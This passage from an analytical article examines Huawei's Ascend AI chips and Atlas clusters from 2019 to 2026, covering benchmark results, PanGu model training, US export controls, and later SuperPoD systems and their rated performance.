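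The side-by-side comparison with the V100 is also hard to interpret, because differences other than the chips could have affected the scores. The V100 servers ran Google's TensorFlow with 30 processor cores and 128 GB of memory each, while the Ascend servers ran MindSpore with 191 cores and 512 GB.

### "Ascend to Science"

In July 2026, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Peng Cheng Laboratory published measurements of the 2019 chip, which they call the 910A, and its successors. For the paper, *Ascend to Science*, they adapted five scientific programs to the Ascend family. All of them work at the laboratory, but they thank the team behind Bisheng C++, the programming interface they used, for "sustained technical collaboration". Bisheng is a Huawei product, so the company helped with the software.

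Their first-generation servers match Huawei's specification of the Atlas 800, down to the four Kunpeng 920 processors and the RoCE network. (Ren and colleagues list two processors per server and an InfiniBand network. Two Kunpeng 920s do not have the 191 cores they allocated, so the later description is probably the correct one.)

The most useful result for judging Huawei's specifications concerns matrix multiplication. Scientific programs often need 32-bit numbers, but the chip's cube units take 16-bit ones. Xue and colleagues split each 32-bit matrix into a high part and a low part, so that

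A × B ≈ A_high × B_high + A_high × B_low + A_low × B_high.

Xue and colleagues split each 32-bit number into a high and a low 16-bit part, and drop the product of the two low parts because it is tiny. Each 32-bit multiplication then takes three 16-bit ones, and the relative error falls from around 10^-4 to around 10^-7. A single 910A sustained about 60 TFLOPS this way, so its cube units were doing about 180 TFLOPS of 16-bit work, or 70 percent of the advertised 256. The paper reports nearly 75 percent, presumably because it uses a slightly lower peak.

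The chip can approach Huawei's rated speed on work that suits it, but a comparison of speeds per chip shows that ResNet-50 suits it much less well. The figures for Huawei's two runs assume 24 billion operations per photograph, and the figure for the 59.8-second run also assumes 72.8 epochs.

| Work | Who ran it | Chips | TFLOPS per chip | Share of rated peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch of 32 | Huawei | 1 | 43 | 17% |
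| ResNet-50 in 59.8 seconds | Huawei | 1,024 | 37 | 14% |
| AIPerf | Ren and colleagues | 4,096 | 47.5 | 19% |
| Matrix multiplication | Xue and colleagues | 1 | 180 | 70% |

A simulation of a quantum computer with 30 qubits and 30 layers of operations took 27.5 seconds on a 910A and 22.2 seconds on one of the two dies in the later 910C. The newer die is rated 48 percent higher in FP16 but was only 24 percent faster. Its memory bandwidth is a third higher, which is closer to the gain, and Xue and colleagues conclude that moving data is the main bottleneck in this program.

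They also ran HPL-MxP, a supercomputer benchmark that solves a very large system of linear equations mostly in low precision and then corrects the answer to high precision. Unlike AIPerf, it requires the servers to work together on one problem. Performance grew roughly in line with the number of servers, but only because the program did much of its communication while the chips were computing. On 128 of the first-generation chips, group exchanges between chips made up over 90 percent of the communication time that the program could not overlap with computing. Averaging gradients is the same general kind of exchange. The result suggests that the network can support close cooperation among 16 servers, an eighth of the number in the 2019 cluster, if programmers do the work of overlapping communication with computing.

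### Large language models

The longest tests of the chips came from training language models. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters. A team from Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University trained it with MindSpore on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips. The laboratory provided Cloud Brain II for the work, so the training ran on half of an Atlas 900.

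The model's 200 billion parameters occupy 400 GB at 16 bits each, and an Ascend 910 has 32 GB of memory, so no chip could hold the full copy that plain data-parallel training requires. The team had to divide individual layers among chips and also place successive groups of layers on different chips. In one respect this demanded more of the network than ResNet-50 did, because intermediate results had to cross it as well as gradients. *PanGu-α* is good evidence that an Atlas 900 could run one training job on twice as many chips as the 2019 cluster had, but it has no bearing on whether the smaller cluster could finish ResNet-50 in under a minute.

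In their 2023 paper "PanGu-Σ", Huawei's researchers describe a language model of that name with 1.085 trillion parameters. They report training it on 329 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 100 days, using 512 Ascend 910 chips. They do not call the machine an Atlas 900, so it is safer to treat the run as evidence about the chip than about the product.

The figures imply an average of about 38,000 tokens per second, or 74 per chip. Converting this to a share of peak performance would require knowing how many parameters each token passes through. PanGu-Σ sends each token through only a small part of the network, so using the full trillion parameters would overstate the chips' utilization many times over. Training a model of this size with a standard method takes about 17 TB of memory, and the 512 chips have 16 TB in total, so the team also kept part of the model in the servers'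 ordinary memory. Huawei ran both this test and the 2019 one itself, but a 100-day run requires much more reliability than a one-minute run.

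## Later machines in the line, 2020 to 2026

By the time Huawei trained PanGu-Σ, US rules had kept it from ordering new Ascend 910s for about two years. Because of the same rules, Huawei had to build the machines that followed the Atlas 900 from whatever chips it could still get.

### How Huawei lost its chipmaker

On 16 May 2019, four months before the Atlas 900 launch, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that companies may supply only with a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also lists 68 affiliates, including HiSilicon, which designs the Ascend chips, and sets a "presumption of denial" for licence applications. But this first restriction covered only goods subject to US export rules. Chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan mostly fell outside those rules, so TSMC could keep making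 the Ascend 910.

The department closed this gap a year later. A new rule from its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), extended US controls to certain foreign-made goods when the supplier knows they are going to Huawei. It mainly targeted chips that Huawei designs and a contract manufacturer makes with American technology, which nearly every advanced factory uses. The rule took effect on 15 May 2020, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items*. The Federal Register published it four days later as *Amendments to General Prohibition Three* (2020). Chips already in production could still ship until 14 September 2020, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule* (2020). In August, the bureau's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity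 List* (2020) extended the rule to chips that other companies design, so Huawei could not simply buy a substitute.

Normal supply of the Ascend 910 therefore lasted about eight months after the first cards shipped in early 2020. TechInsights concluded that Huawei could no longer supply systems with the chip, only rent out the ones it had, and was too pessimistic in calling Huawei's AI ambitions "impossible" until it resolved the sanctions. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei had sold 600,000 of the later 910B chips and 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026.

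Sources disagree about who made the 910C. Lockwood's referenced notes on the Ascend family name the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and its second-generation 7-nanometre process. But Epoch AI's report on Huawei's chip roadmap cites a teardown that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to the report, Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025. Both accounts could be right, since a teardown identifies only the maker of the chip examined, and the report says only that "many" of the dies came from TSMC.

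The next chip, the Ascend 950, relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Like the 910C, it has two compute dies, but Huawei shrank each from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. According to the Epoch report, Huawei probably did this to improve yield, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's.

### The successors

| Machine | Launched or shown | Chip | Chips | Network |
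|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 PoD | undated | Ascend, model not given | 64 per cabinet, up to 4,096 | probably Ethernet between servers |
| Atlas 900 SuperCluster | September 2023 | probably 910B | up to 18,000 | Ethernet switches |
| Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD | March 2025 | 910C | 384 | UnifiedBus 1.0 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | July 2026 | 950DT | 1,024 | UnifiedBus 2.0 |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | announced September 2026 | 960 | up to 4,096 | UnifiedBus with new optics |

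The Atlas 900 PoD is probably the 2019 cabinet sold as a unit for building larger clusters. Huawei's *Atlas 900 PoD* lists 64 Ascend chips and 32 Kunpeng 920 processors in a liquid-cooled cabinet that draws at most 43 kW. Eight of the 2019 servers contain the same number of each. A cluster can have up to 4,096 chips in 64 cabinets, which matches the size of Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II.

Huawei announced the Atlas 900 SuperCluster at its 2023 conference and aimed it at language models with more than a trillion parameters. The company said that two layers of its newest switches could connect 2,250 servers, or 18,000 chips. Those figures are the network's limit and don't show that Huawei had built a cluster of that size.

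The Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, launched in March 2025, was a bigger change. Huawei uses "SuperPoD" for a group of processors connected so tightly that they work like one computer; the press also uses "supernode". Eric Xu, who announced the first Ascend cluster in 2018, said in his 2025 keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the A3 has up to 384 chips and delivers up to 300 PFLOPS. Huawei Cloud rents it out as CloudMatrix 384. Lockwood gives a price of $8.2 million.

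Xu did not say which number format the 300 PFLOPS refers to, but other figures from Huawei make it possible to work this out. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, report 6,688 tokens per second per chip and 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOPS, which implies a peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS per chip. They ran the model with 8-bit integers, and Ascend chips have typically been half as fast at 16 bits. At 750 TFLOPS each, 384 chips reach 288 PFLOPS, so Xu's figure is a 16-bit one, rounded up a little. On paper, then, 384 of these chips slightly outperform the 1,024 in the 2019 cluster. (The paper calls the chip simply "Ascend 910", which invites confusion with the 2019 design.)

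Zuo and colleagues tested how fast the system answers queries with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from China, and claim better efficiency than published results on Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips. Most of them work at Huawei and the rest at SiliconFlow, which took part in the project. Their results are more detailed than anything Huawei published about the 59.8-second run, but they concern running a finished model and provide little information about training.

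### How a SuperPoD's network differs

In the 2019 cluster, chips in the same group of four exchanged data at 30 GB per second, but each chip had only 12.5 GB per second of Ethernet bandwidth to other servers.

This is good enough for data-parallel training, but large language models often need other ways of dividing the work. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications within one layer and must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In expert parallelism, chips hold different sub-networks, called experts, and each token must be sent to the chips with the experts it needs. According to Zuo and colleagues, the slow links between servers force many operators to keep such groups of chips inside a single server.

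A SuperPoD has one network, UnifiedBus, that connects all of its processors directly and gives their memory a common set of addresses, so a chip can read from or write to distant memory much as it uses its own. Huawei calls this design "centered on memory semantics". The 2019 network also allowed direct writes between servers, but the sending chip had to pass each request to a network port first. Zuo and colleagues used the new network to spread DeepSeek-R1's experts over 320 dies, one expert per die. Each chip has two dies, so this took 160 chips, the same number as in 20 of the 2019 servers.

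Xu said that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, while optical cables reach further but fail more often. 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, an article for the Chinese trade site IT168, reports that the Atlas 950 uses electrical links inside each cabinet and optical links between cabinets. Xu claimed that Huawei had made the optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds of a fault. No outside test supports the reliability figure yet.

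The IT168 article also blames Ethernet for the 419 interruptions Meta had in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs. But Meta attributed only about 8 percent of them to switches and cables. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused far more, and a faster network would not prevent those failures.

### The same number of chips, seven years apart

Huawei first showed a working Atlas 950 SuperPoD to the public in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, as Li (2026) had reported it would in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*. The machine on display had 1,024 chips in 16 computing cabinets, the same as the 2019 cluster, so the two are easy to compare. The newer figures below are all ratings, not measurements, and come from the cabinet specifications in Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD*, multiplied by 16 where necessary.

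| | Atlas 900, 2019 | Atlas 950, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP16 | 262 PFLOPS | 498 PFLOPS | 1.9 |
| Peak in FP8 | not supported | 941 PFLOPS | |
| Peak in FP4 | not supported | 1,826 PFLOPS | |
| High-bandwidth memory per chip | 32 GB | 96 GB | 3 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.2 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 3.3 |
| Link per chip, each direction | 12.5 GB/s between servers | 840 GB/s | 67 |
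| Power | 736 kW | about 1,600 kW | 2.2 |

Peak FP16 performance has less than doubled in seven years, and power has risen slightly more than performance. This is largely because Huawei gets only about 8 percent more FP16 performance from each square millimetre of silicon than in 2019. The Ascend 910 had a compute die of 456 square millimetres, according to TechInsights, and the 950 has two of about 400 each, which gives it 1.75 times the area and 1.9 times the performance. The 950 is slower in FP16 than the 910C, at 486 TFLOPS per chip against about 750, because its dies are much smaller.

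The newer chip makes up for this with formats that use fewer bits. FP8 roughly doubles the peak and FP4 roughly doubles it again, for work that tolerates the lower precision. Most of the sevenfold improvement from the 2019 cluster's FP16 figure to the Atlas 950's FP4 figure comes from the change of format.

The biggest improvement is in the links. Huawei quotes 1.68 TB per second per chip counting both directions, or 840 GB per second each way. In the earlier ResNet-50 example, exchanging gradients took 8 milliseconds over a 100-gigabit link. At 840 GB per second it would take about 0.12 milliseconds. This 67-fold speedup is a maximum, because Huawei doesn't say how much of the bandwidth is available between cabinets and how much only within one.

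Huawei advertises the 1,024-chip system at 1 EFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS) in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in FP4. The figures for the listed cabinets add up to 6 percent less in FP8 and 9 percent less in FP4. Judging by Lockwood's notes, the two sets of figures may describe different versions of the 950DT, which Huawei lists with 36, 32 and 28 cores. The advertised totals fit the 36-core version, while the cabinet figures equal Lockwood's figures for the 32-core version.

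The advertised 256 TB of memory must include the memory of the general-purpose processors (CPUs) as well as that of the AI chips. At 96 GB each, the AI chips have 96 TB in total, counting 1,024 GB to the TB, and even the 144 GB version of the chip would bring this only to 144 TB. The CPUs can hold another 12 TB per cabinet, or 192 TB in all.

But the two kinds of memory together could reach 288 TB, which doesn't match 256 TB either. Huawei says the system supports "256 TB unified global memory addressing", and 256 TB is exactly 2^48 bytes, the most that a 48-bit address can cover. So 256 TB may be the most memory the chips can address rather than the amount installed. The fair comparison with the 32 TB of 2019 is 96 TB.

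### Shipped and announced

The 384-chip A3 has the best evidence of wide use. Xu counted more than 300 installed systems in September 2025, and the IT168 article reports more than 750 by the following July. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports more than 1,000 as of Huawei's conference in September 2026. All three numbers come from Huawei. The last figure is plausible, because a thousand full systems would contain 384,000 chips, or 42 percent of the 910Cs that Cottier and Bye think Huawei had sold by March.

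The Atlas 950 is at an earlier stage. Huawei said in September that systems with its chip had entered commercial use, without saying how many. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives planned start dates for the cloud service of 30 September in China and 30 November in other countries. Both dates have passed, but an advance announcement doesn't show that the service opened on time, and Huawei's first Ascend cluster missed its promised quarter in 2019. Foreign customers may have to rent the system through the cloud anyway. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips widely abroad because it cannot meet demand in China.

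The system is also much smaller than the one Huawei promised. In 2025 Xu described an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, due in the last quarter of 2026, and Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) said that its cloud version would grow from 384 chips to 8,192. Huawei's product page now lists a maximum of 1,024, and the cloud service has the same number. The IT168 article still gives 8,192 as the design's upper limit, but Huawei has not yet shown a system of that size, so it remains an announcement.

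The Atlas 960 has only been announced, and sources differ on its size. Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, a Russian news report, gives 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets, as in Xu's 2025 plan, and Shilov's headline gives the same chip count. TechNode and Lockwood give 4,096, and Lockwood cites Huawei's September 2026 keynote for it. The smaller number is more credible. At Huawei's rating of 2 PFLOPS per chip, 4,096 chips would provide about the announced 8 EFLOPS in FP8, and Jin also reports that the new optical links join up to 4,000 processors. Huawei plans to release the first version of the chip in early 2027, three quarters earlier than originally planned.

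Cottier and Bye independently estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in November 2026. They identified the cooling equipment on satellite images, calculated how much computing power it could support, and used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled the buildings. Their estimate is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that another building will raise the total to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s by late December.

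If all the 910Cs at Horinger are in full A3 systems, the site has about 270 of those systems, more than a quarter of the total Huawei claims. Its peak in 8-bit arithmetic is about 300 times that of the 2019 cluster. It has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in production is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

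Huawei made its latest claim to a world record in 2025, when Xu said that an Atlas 950 SuperCluster would reach the market in late 2026 and "unequivocally be the world's most powerful computing cluster". Each SuperCluster would have 64 SuperPoDs of 8,192 chips, or about 524,000 950DT chips in total. Epoch AI estimates in its roadmap report that Huawei will make 320,000 of these chips in all of 2026, too few for even one SuperCluster. It also rates the chip at about half an H100, so a complete SuperCluster would equal about 260,000 H100s, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 already has.
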